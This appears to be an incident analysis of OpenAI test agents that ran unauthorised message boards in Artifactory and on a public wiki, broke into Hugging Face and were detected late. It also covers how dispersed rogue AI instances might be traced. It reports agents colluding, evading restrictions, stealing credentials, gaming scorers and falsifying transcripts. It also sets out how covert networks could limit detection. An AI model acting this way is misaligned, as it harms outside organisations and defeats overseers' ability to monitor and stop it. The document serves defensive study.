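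Hiding this much traffic would have been extremely difficult with the methods from the experiments on secret collusion. At a rough guess of 150 bits per message, the 63,000 messages contained about 9.5 million bits. Sol's improvised code carried two bits per message, so the agents would have needed almost five million innocent-looking messages, or nearly 4,000 each. Even with a specially trained model, which managed 26 bits per reply, they would have needed over 360,000. Sending the files would have taken still more. A hidden group could limit itself to essential messages, but it would lose most of the discussion through which these agents corrected their mistakes.

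Other agents didn't expose the board either. A search of the transcripts found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none of those agents did. Some thought it wasn't their task, and others saw no way to report it but didn't look for one. Members of human conspiracies often inform on the rest, but here, as in the simulated workplace chat that Kaushik and colleagues studied, no participant helped the defender.

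### Other improvised boards

The main board was one of several channels the agents used. On 26 June, before OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory, an agent came across a bulletin board where agents with different tasks were leaving each other notes in the descriptive fields of stored files. In July, agents also used other parts of Artifactory, shared files through an outside service, and passed information through datasets on Hugging Face. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the unsanctioned communication through Artifactory in that period. Wijk and colleagues think the channels outside Artifactory carried only a small minority of the relevant messages.

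These boards often started without any plan to communicate. According to OpenAI, an agent would typically leave a note or file as a reminder to itself, and another agent would find it and realise that the same place could hold messages. Removing the tools that agents are meant to use for talking is therefore not enough to prevent such boards, because any storage that two agents can both read and write could become one.

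Several OpenAI researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models involved had tended to create unauthorised message boards since at least May. Wijk and colleagues add that similar boards have appeared in incidents with other companies' agents, and refer to a case reported by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *Incident Report* describes agents that took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber test. Those agents had open access to the internet, which has far more places to leave messages than a single package repository.

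## How the message board and the attack came to light

A team at OpenAI saw agents using the message board about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, and on-call staff identified it again two weeks before. Neither sighting led the company to stop the agents. In this table, the events inside OpenAI come from its technical report, and the account of the intrusion comes from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

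| Date | What drew attention | Who noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | Messages on the board and forbidden internet access | A team at OpenAI | Nothing that stopped either |
| 27 June | Agents scanning OpenAI's internal network | A monitoring tool, then on-call staff | Identified the board, let the test continue |
| 4–5 July | Artifactory stopped working under the load | Monitoring systems, then incident responders | Rebuilt Artifactory, which erased the board |
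| 11–13 July | Break-in at Hugging Face | Hugging Face's detection system and staff | Cut off the agents |
| 19 July | Unusual requests involving Artifactory's login roles | A monitoring tool, then incident responders | Began stopping the tests |
| 20 July | The same stolen credentials in two investigations | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Realised they were investigating the same attack |

### Three early warnings

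The sighting in late May is the only one in which the messages exposed the agents. OpenAI does not say what the team did with the information, only that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings contributed to the incident.

According to the technical report, some OpenAI employees knew about the message board, but the people who led the response in July did not. Fortune's earlier *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) says that OpenAI's employees did not know about it.

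The agents were discovered on 27 June, when a monitoring tool detected a hostile port sweep, in which a program tries many entry points on a network to find which services respond. The responders traced it to an ExploitGym test and found that the agents were using Artifactory both as a message board and as a route to other machines. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

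OpenAI doesn't explain this advice. One plausible reason is that an agent scanning a network during a hacking test looked like it was doing its job. The responders had the facts right but misjudged how serious the situation was. Agents had gained administrator access to Artifactory the day before.

A week later, the volume of the agents' activity overloaded Artifactory and led to their discovery. Artifactory stopped working late on 4 July, a Saturday and a public holiday in the United States. An alert followed on 5 July, and responders opened a security incident. They found an unauthorised user account and added scripts that could run commands, and concluded that someone had taken over Artifactory with administrator rights.

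This was correct but incomplete. OpenAI took Artifactory offline, revoked the agents' login details, blocked the weakness they had used and reported it to JFrog, which makes the software. A rebuilt Artifactory was running early on 6 July, and the cyber tests resumed the next day. The rebuild incidentally erased the message board. The leaders of the response did not know the board existed or why it mattered, even though on-call staff had identified it eight days earlier.

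Heavy traffic did expose the agents once, but the responders didn't learn from it that the agents were communicating. The load came from everything the agents were doing in Artifactory, including running commands and fetching material from the internet, and OpenAI doesn't say what share of it was messages. A server can be overloaded for many reasons, and the responders looked for a break-in and found one, so they had little reason to look for another explanation.

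The repairs removed the shared login that agents had used to write on the old board, but the first confirmed message on a new board dates from the afternoon of 8 July, less than three days after the rebuild. This time the agents used folder names, which they could create without logging in. If the responders had known that agents were using Artifactory to talk to each other, they could have checked whether any other part of it allowed the same thing.

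### Two weeks without an alert

OpenAI describes no further alert until 19 July, though the agents left other traces before then. Three early attempts to reach outside websites through the rebuilt Artifactory produced errors on 6 July, and OpenAI's network controls blocked another attempt to reach the internet on 9 July. These failures resemble the failed lookups that reveal botnets, but OpenAI does not report that anyone followed them up.

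By 20 July, the part of Artifactory that contained the message board held about 20 million files and folders. About 1.2 million of them had names starting with "zz", which marked the agents' messages. From a first look, Wijk and colleagues think that agents trying to cheat on their tests produced most of the rest, and that less than 5% of it came from ordinary use of Artifactory. Someone who read a sample of the entries would probably have noticed that something was wrong.

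OpenAI had a more direct way to find out, because before the incident it used automated monitors to read the written reasoning of agents in many of its training runs and most of its internal coding work. But OpenAI says these monitors were not running on the tests in which the attack took place. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told Fortune that keeping a close watch on agents' logs is "101 of agent monitoring".

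### How Hugging Face noticed

Hugging Face could not see the board or the agents' reasoning, only what the agents did to its systems. It uses a language model to separate real threats from everyday noise in its security signals. According to its 16 July disclosure, several of these signals in combination revealed the break-in.

The company's later technical timeline is more critical. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), several security tools produced signals during the attack, but nobody raised their priority or connected them in time. The two accounts are compatible if Hugging Face made the connection late. On Thursday 16 July it wrote that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", and its staff cut off the agents on Monday 13 July, more than two days after the agents first obtained internal data.

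Rob T. Lee, a former chief of research at the security training institute SANS and co-author of a post-mortem of the breach, writes that the agents' early probing appeared as low-confidence signals, each below the level at which staff would investigate. A running score like BotSniffer's might have raised an alarm earlier, if Hugging Face could tell which probes belonged together.

It also didn't help that most of the break-in took place over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

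Hugging Face had detected the attack by 16 July, but it still did not know which AI model the attacker was using, whether that model was commercial or one that anybody could download, or how many agents were involved. Its disclosure refers to a swarm of short-lived sandboxes, while the technical timeline mostly describes a single "agent". Wijk and colleagues later counted about 700 participants. Many of them worked through the same hacked outside server and stolen accounts, which may be why they looked like one attacker to Hugging Face.

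### Two investigations of the same attack

OpenAI learned of the break-in from Hugging Face's public disclosure. On 17 July, unaware that its own agents had carried out the attack, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates this inquiry to 16 July, based on a talk by OpenAI's staff.

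A new round of hostile acts, this time against OpenAI's own infrastructure, triggered the alert on 19 July. The alert had no apparent connection with Hugging Face. While investigating, OpenAI's responders found that the agents had been keeping files, including credentials for Hugging Face, in an account on another company's storage service. On 20 July they asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because of the attack it had just disclosed.

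Hugging Face's own investigation had also found the storage account and the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory, but Hugging Face did not know whose agents had broken in. OpenAI had the agents' transcripts and the message board, but did not know that the agents had broken into Hugging Face. The companies made the connection because OpenAI asked for help with some passwords, four days after Hugging Face had made the attack public.

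### From one address to a list of members

Once OpenAI knew about the board, finding the agents that had used it was fairly easy. To select the first transcripts for the outside investigators, OpenAI searched for signs of the intrusion, such as the names of hacked services, and found about 285. It later searched the transcripts of 7–13 July for a single string, the board's address followed by "zz", and found 1,196, about four times as many.

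Wijk and colleagues checked how complete this list was by picking 100 messages at random and searching the transcripts for the action that had posted each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection had written well over 95% of the messages. Each transcript belonged to a known run, so the check worked even though the agents had invented their own names.

Defenders who have found a control channel can therefore use it to list the participants, much as they did with Conficker's meeting points. Inside a developer's systems, the list is more precise than it was for Conficker because it identifies individual instances, not just internet addresses. But the method requires stored transcripts. Without them, a defender who knew the board's address would have had to rely on whatever connection records Artifactory kept.

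The list had gaps and included some agents that had done little wrong. The two searches together returned about 1,300 transcripts, so roughly 100 of those with signs of the intrusion were not in the second set. About 500 of the 1,200 agents on the board did not take part in the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI quotes some that read about the attack and refused to join. The list is good enough for deciding which agents to shut down, but not for determining what each of them did.

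Working that out was far more expensive. Wijk and colleagues had to reassemble 1.2 million entries into about 70,000 messages and files, and many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. They estimate that their AI analysts used about $400,000 of API credits (paid access to a model) over six days on site, or roughly $300 per transcript. OpenAI provided the credits and raised the investigators' usage limit for its model from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute, help that few outside defenders could expect.

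Hugging Face wanted AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but the commercial models it tried first refused because their safeguards could not distinguish a victim studying an attack from an attacker. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own machines, and finished in hours what it says would normally take days. The agents had also scrambled some of the data they took. According to noze, a simple search of the logs recovered only a quarter of the stolen secrets that investigators found after applying the agents' key.

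The effort of reading every message protects rogue agents less than it may appear, because a developer can search for an address and shut down every instance that used it without understanding the messages. The developer has to read them afterwards to learn what the agents took, which accounts they still control and whether they have another channel. OpenAI had to disable 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used for messages, so finding the main board didn't reveal every place where they had written.

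It is also unclear how far defenders can trust transcripts. Some agents trying to fool the scorer found a way to make a transcript show one command while the system ran another. Wijk and colleagues found clear signs of this in at least 96 transcripts. All the cases they saw were small, obvious tests, and the steps an agent took to set up the trick remained visible. OpenAI, however, says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, which is hard to reconcile with the altered transcripts the investigators describe. If a later group of agents mastered the technique, a search for the board's address could miss some members.

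### Were the agents too fast to stop?

If copies of an AI can reach their goal before anyone reacts, it may not matter much that their messages expose them. The sources measure the length of the July attack from different starting points. All the periods below end with the last recorded action, at 14:14 UTC on 13 July.

| Start (UTC) | What happened then | Time to the end |
|---|---|---|
| 8 July, 16:01 | First confirmed message on the new board | 4.9 days |
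| 9 July, 02:28 | First recovered action on the way to Hugging Face | 4.5 days |
| 11 July, 04:38 | First disclosure of internal data by a Hugging Face server | 2.4 days |
| 11 July, 16:07 | First command run on a Hugging Face server | 1.9 days |

The figure of four and a half days comes from Hugging Face's technical timeline, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. That period covers about 17,600 actions and includes two days in which the agents were mostly working on an outside server they had taken over. Hugging Face learned about those two days only because it recovered logs from that server during its response. According to the same timeline, quoted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the agents spent roughly two and a half days inside the company's own infrastructure. This is consistent with OpenAI's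 dates for the break-in, 11–13 July.

Parts of the attack were very fast. The agents posted Hugging Face's credentials on their board 26 minutes after one of the company's servers first disclosed them. They went from running a command on one machine to administrator-level access on several clusters in under 13 hours. About 44% of recorded actions fell on Saturday 11 July, so a defender who began investigating on Monday would have been too late to stop the break-in from spreading.

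OpenAI's alert on 19 July came almost six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended. OpenAI's responders then took about five and a half hours to begin stopping the tests. In that time, agents read 956 secrets from one of OpenAI's storage services, including credentials belonging to the tool that had raised the alert.

The agents were fast only at some stages, and the defenders had enough time to act on what they already knew. The port sweep had led OpenAI's staff to the first board two weeks before the break-in, and the new board existed for two and a half days before Hugging Face lost any internal data. The defenders were late mainly because the information didn't reach the people who could have used it, or because those people misjudged it.

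The attack also lasted as long as it did because the agents had to look for a way in, share what they found and try again after failures. That work produced many of the messages that could have let OpenAI catch them. A group that already had working credentials and a complete plan might need only the last 13 hours, and would have less to discuss. The July case therefore somewhat supports the argument from speed for short, well-prepared plans, but not for plans that require days of searching.

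This case can't show whether the defenders would have stopped the agents before they reached their goal. The agents had not found a way to fool the scorer by 13 July, but the check they were trying to get past didn't exist. Hugging Face still suffered damage. Lee writes that the company rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure because scattered pieces of test code looked just like real malware.

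Late detection also let later agents use what the first group had left behind. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found a signing key and code that had remained in Artifactory after the first group was cut off, and used them to regain administrator access.

### What OpenAI changed

In August, OpenAI announced that it was adding stronger monitoring throughout development and rewriting its Preparedness Framework, the document that sets out how it handles dangerous capabilities (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). The details followed on 26 August.

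OpenAI's most important change is to require automated monitoring of written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or tests. For models in the class of Astra, OpenAI's next, more capable model, the requirement also covers all other tool use. The monitors also check the agents' actions. OpenAI wants them to notify staff of concerning activity within 30 minutes, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour.

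Responders to these serious alerts must then pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On 27 June, the staff correctly understood what the agents were doing and still let them continue. Under the new rule, explaining the activity is not enough, because a violation during a hacking test still counts as real. The rule's effect depends largely on which alerts OpenAI classes as serious, and it was still developing these categories in August. It says they will cover unauthorised coordination between agents or between separate runs, so a message board should be a reason to escalate even if it has caused no damage.

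OpenAI is also adding sensors on individual machines, checks for unusual volumes of traffic on permitted connections, and tools for stopping a whole type of test at once. It is working on a system that would end a test automatically if nobody responded to an alert. Some of the new alarms will be traps, such as decoys with no legitimate use.

Lee recommends using fake credentials and fake systems as traps because agents cannot easily tell them from real ones. On 10 July, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials on the internet and posted them on the board. If one had been a decoy, the first agent to try it would have set off an alarm, and hundreds of others could have done the same because it was shared on the board.

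OpenAI claims that its current monitoring of written reasoning would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That would have been by the early morning of 10 July at the latest, about a day and a half after the new board appeared. The claim is plausible because the agents discussed their plans openly and rarely tried to hide them from people. But the company tested its monitors on an incident it already understood, and it says it used hindsight to make them better at finding this kind of behaviour in its review of past runs. It does not report how often they flag harmless work. If false alarms are common, which is possible given the base rates in ordinary traffic, the 30-minute rule will either interrupt a lot of research or put staff under pressure to dismiss alerts quickly.

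## What traffic records can show about dispersed AI instances

OpenAI could list the agents that had used its message board because it had stored their transcripts. If those agents had been running on rented servers or hacked computers, no single company would have had such a record. Defenders would have had to identify them from account details, addresses and connection logs spread across many organisations.

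METR, a research organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, described this threat in 2024 and called it rogue replication. In its account, instances outside their developer's control make money, for example through online fraud, and use it to buy or rent computing power for more copies. They spread the copies over many hidden clusters of machines so that authorities who find one cluster don't find the rest. METR thought the instances could probably keep most clusters hidden if they competently used known methods of staying anonymous.

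This depends on keeping the clusters separate. If two of them pay for servers through the same account or collect instructions from the same website, a defender who finds one may be able to find the other. Each cluster would need its own arrangements, but copies of one model might tend to make the same choices, as copies of GPT-4 sometimes did when Motwani and colleagues asked them to name a code.

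Agents have become much better at copying themselves to other computers. The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves* reports on tests in which agents had to break into a computer, install a model there and start it running. The best models' success rate rose from 6% to 81% within a year. In one run, an agent left copies on machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. But the target computers had weak defences, and Palisade Research, which ran the tests, told the agents which machines to attack. The tests also did not measure the ability to stay hidden or coordinate.

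*Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) still classed full escape as hypothetical on 9 October 2026, although AI agents had already broken out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. No public case of a long-lived, dispersed network of rogue instances seems to have emerged by that date. This doesn't prove that none exists, since a well-hidden network would not be public. But without a public case, any claim about how defenders would find such a network is an inference from related cases.

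Some experts expect such a case soon. Gulf News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months. It also quotes Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, as saying that once an AI rents computers from an outside company, "there's no one to turn you off". His claim is too strong, because the company that owns the computers can turn them off, though it would first need a reason to suspect that customer.

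### Who can see what

Several parties could each notice part of a dispersed group:

| Observer | What its records can show | What it usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a hosted model | Accounts, payments, prompts and replies | Instances that run their own copy of the weights |
| Cloud host | Customers, payments, machines rented, addresses contacted, amount of data | Contents of encrypted traffic, and what customers' programs are doing |
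| Network operator | Addresses, timing and packet sizes on its own lines | Contents of encrypted traffic, and who rents the machine at an address |
| Service used as a meeting place | Posts and files, account names, visitors' addresses, times of visits | Which instance is behind an address or name |
| Victim | Logins, commands and connections on its own servers | What the attackers do elsewhere |

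Ordinary web encryption protects a message on its way to a website, but the website can read it. If an AI instance posted a message on a wiki, a network operator might see only that a machine had contacted the wiki, while the wiki's owner could read the post unless the instances had encrypted its text first.

The law limits how these parties can pool their records. In the United States, the Stored Communications Act generally lets a cloud provider give account and connection records to another company, but not the contents of messages. The government usually needs a court order or similar legal process to obtain either, though there are exceptions for emergencies. Other countries have their own rules, so defenders tracing Palisade's four copies would have faced four legal systems.

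Companies may also choose not to share what they know. After the July 2026 attack, OpenAI and Hugging Face each had half of the explanation and combined them largely by luck. An earlier incident on a public website shows a similar division of records more clearly.

### A message board on a German wiki

collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, which four researchers published on 4 September 2026, describes about 18,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents were looking up information on the web for timed tasks. They were supposed to be able to read websites but not write to them. They found a way around this and used a 25-year-old German wiki to exchange answers and ways of getting past their restrictions.

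These agents ran inside OpenAI's systems, so they were not the kind of dispersed network METR described. But their meeting place was on the open internet, where several outsiders could observe it.

The wiki's moderator was the first outsider known to have noticed. *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) reports that the agents began posting lists of links on 24 May and that the moderator removed them as spam on 2 June. About 13,000 edits followed in the week from 16 June. On 19 June agents noticed that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, and they made backup copies with names beginning "ZZZ". The moderator could read every message and see that something was wrong, but he could only delete pages, which didn't stop the agents.

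Activity on the wiki fell to zero on 22 June. Digital Trends' *Another can of worms opens about AI agents going rogue* reports that OpenAI had noticed unusual spikes in network traffic and cut off the agents' access. If so, traffic volume exposed the agents to the one party that could stop them. The four researchers inferred OpenAI's role from the timing, since activity collapsed a day after the company's staff found out about the wiki.

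OpenAI did not tell the public about the incident. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company acknowledged it only after weeks of silence. The four researchers found the posts independently while searching the internet for unauthorised AI activity, more than two months after most of the posting had ended. They could still read almost all of the messages because the wiki's edit history is public.

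The wiki's records were much less useful for identifying the agents. NDTV's *Thousands Of AI Agents. One Wiki* reports that the agents used more than 3,700 names, and that most of the traffic in the server logs came from Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI uses. An Azure address does not identify the customer who rented the machine, let alone the instance running on it. Some of the traffic also came from other cloud companies and from Tor, a network that conceals users' addresses. One agent impersonated the site's administrator with a username in which a Cyrillic letter replaced a nearly identical Latin one. collusion.wiki could attribute the posts to OpenAI partly because the agents repeatedly said they were OpenAI's, which instances trying to stay hidden presumably would not do.

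The choice of site also made the messages easy to notice. People had edited the wiki only about 20 times in the previous decade, so 13,000 edits in a week could hardly have been normal use. The same number of posts on a large social network would have been a tiny fraction of its traffic.

A group that recruits new machines also has to contact unfamiliar ones, some of which may be traps. In the summer of 2026, the security company Symantec set up a honeypot, a decoy that looked like a poorly protected AI system. A malicious agent found it and tried to recruit it into a network that stole passwords and mined cryptocurrency. The agent sent the decoy its full instructions, which allowed the agent to take up to 100,000 steps without human approval. This agent was doing what its criminal operators built it to do, but a rogue instance searching for machines could fall into the same trap.

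The honeypot revealed much more about the agent's methods than about the size of the operation. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* says that Symantec recorded more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses, but could not say how many attackers were behind them or how many victims there were. The defenders who fought Conficker also struggled to work out the number of machines from the number of addresses.

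### What encrypted traffic gives away

Many AI services send a reply in small pieces while the model is still writing it. Encryption leaves the timing of each piece visible, and also its size, because it adds a fixed amount to the length. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025), a Microsoft study, tested whether someone watching the connection could use the timing and sizes to work out what a user had asked about.

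McDonald and Bar Or chose one topic, whether money laundering is legal, and had a language model write 100 versions of the question. They sent each version 100 times to each of 28 commercial models, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions, and recorded only the size and timing of the encrypted pieces of traffic. They trained classifiers on 80 of the versions and tested them on the other 20.

McDonald and Bar Or project that for 17 of the 28 models, an observer could pick out 20% of the money-laundering conversations without any false alarms, even if only one conversation in 10,000 was about that topic. The data don't support a projection that strong. Even if none of the 11,716 unrelated questions had set off a false alarm, the true false-positive rate could plausibly be as high as one in 3,900. At that rate, an observer would get about 13 false alarms for each conversation correctly flagged.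 McDonald and Bar Or themselves advise interpreting these projections conservatively.

McDonald and Bar Or notified the providers in June 2025. OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft introduced defences between August and October. Some others declined or never replied. OpenAI and Microsoft now add random text of varying length to each piece of a reply. On Microsoft's version of GPT-4o mini, the padding reduced the classifier's average precision from 97.5% to 92.9%. Sending several words at a time worked better for most models. McDonald and Bar Or think that random padding probably removes the practical risk from current methods, but not all of the leak.

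These defences protect users from surveillance. They also take information away from a network operator who is looking for rogue instances.

Encrypted traffic can also reveal what a team of agents is working on. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, recorded teams of two to five agents doing ten kinds of task, such as bargaining, fixing software bugs and analysing contracts. The observer could see the encrypted traffic between the agents and their model, but not the messages between agents. Random guessing would identify the kind of task 10% of the time.

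| Traffic the observer sees | Agents contact each other directly | A central planner relays everything |
|---|---|---|
| One agent's | 66.5% | 78.0% |
| Up to four agents' | 84.3% | 85.9% |

An observer may therefore learn something about a group's plan from a single member, without seeing the group communicate. But every recording belonged to one of ten kinds of task, and the observer knew where each began and ended. Real network traffic has no marked boundaries between tasks, and most of it would fit none of the ten kinds. Accuracy also fell from 83% to 52% when the researchers trained the classifier on one way of organising the team and tested it on the other.

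Both studies also depend on traffic between an agent and a model on another machine. An instance that runs stolen weights on its own server doesn't need to send its prompts and replies over the internet, so defenders would have no such traffic to record. The instance would still have to contact other instances, websites and victims.

Websites can sometimes recognise agents from the way they connect and behave. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, built a test website and had six kinds of AI agent, some humans and several ordinary web crawlers visit it. A simple classifier told them all apart without error. Claude and Gemini opened connections in almost the same way but moved the mouse and used the keyboard differently. But the conditions were controlled, and the agents weren't trying to disguise themselves.

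Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, tried something similar from the network, where an observer sees only the encrypted traffic between a user and an agent. Their classifier picked the right agent out of 50 in 86.7% of cases. Both this classifier and the one from Kang and colleagues identify which product someone is using, so two copies of the same agent could look identical to either classifier even if only one copy was obeying its owner.

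### How many links a group needs

A dispersed group can reduce the evidence it leaves by limiting who contacts whom. If each of 1,200 instances contacts every other one directly, there are 1,200 × 1,199 / 2 = 719,400 links. If they all use a shared website instead, there are 1,200 links, but anyone who controls the website can see all of them.

Alternatively, each instance could have just four contacts, which makes 2,400 links with no centre. News then has to pass from one instance to the next. It reaches four instances in the first round of contacts and at most 12 more in the second, because each of the four has only three contacts besides the one that sent it the news.

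| Arrangement | Links | Contacts that one captured instance can reveal | Rounds until everyone has the news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone contacts everyone | 719,400 | 1,199 | 1 |
| One shared website | 1,200 | The website, whose records may reveal all the others | 2 (one to post, one to read) |
| Four contacts each | 2,400 | 4 | At least 6 |

Suppose the instances that each have four contacts communicate once a day to avoid attention. Copy 212 finds that the password no longer works and passes this on. After five days, at most 485 instances have the news, and at least 715 may still be trying the old password. Communicating every ten minutes would spread the news in about an hour, but the security-control tradeoff still applies, because each instance would contact its neighbours 144 times a day and risk attracting more attention.

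Whether a defender notices the links also depends on how the records are divided. Suppose ten cloud hosts each rent machines to 120 of the 1,200 instances, and each instance has four random contacts. Only about 24 of the 2,400 links would have both ends among a given host's customers. Unless the hosts compare records, they would together see both ends of about 240 links, or a tenth. For the other links, each host sees only a customer contacting an address at another company, which is normal.

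If the instances used a shared website, each host could see 120 of its customers regularly contacting the same address. If almost nobody else visited that address, one host could find its part of the group by itself, much as BotSniffer finds bots, and give the address to the other nine hosts. If the website were popular, only its operator would have much chance of noticing the pattern. The group could move to a new website, but every instance would have to learn the new address.

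These figures are calculated for a hypothetical group. Nobody has measured how a real dispersed group of AI instances would arrange its contacts, or how quickly cloud hosts would notice it.

### Telling rogue agents from ordinary ones

Many people and companies now run legitimate AI agents, which also work at all hours, contact many services and run commands without a human at the keyboard. *When Agents Look Like Beacons* (Sohail, 2026) argues that these agents' regular connections can resemble malware checking in with its operator. In a small test, however, standard monitoring tools flagged neither the agents nor the simulated malware.

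*Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) explains why behaviour alone is weak evidence, even on a computer the defender controls. The paper was written to help companies find AI agents that employees had installed without permission. Canale and Soulis argue that every agent has a "behavioural twin", the same program connected to a service that has nothing to do with AI. Like agents, software installers and administrators' scripts hold a connection open and run commands.

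Canale and Soulis tested this on one Windows computer with 12 simulated agents and nine ordinary workloads. Two rules based only on behaviour flagged every twin as an agent. Their detector, which also checks which service a program contacts and what software is installed, flagged none of the twins and detected every agent in most of its runs. It caught an intermittently active agent in about a third of scans.

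When an employee's agent contacts OpenAI or Anthropic, the identity of the service is a useful clue. A network operator has more trouble using this clue, because AI providers often share content delivery networks with unrelated websites, and relays can give the connection a harmless-looking name. A rogue instance that runs its own weights doesn't have to contact an AI provider.

A detector that recognised every AI agent without error would still not show which agents were rogue. Suppose that one of the ten cloud hosts has a million customers, that 100,000 of them run legitimate agents, and that 120 of its machines, each under a separate account, belong to the rogue group. The detector would flag 100,120 customers, and only about one in 800 would be rogue. To find the 120, the host would need something else that connects them, such as a shared payment method, accounts opened on the same day,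 or visits to the same obscure website. A victim's report could help reveal a connection, because an address in the victim's logs may belong to a customer whose other contacts the host can then examine.
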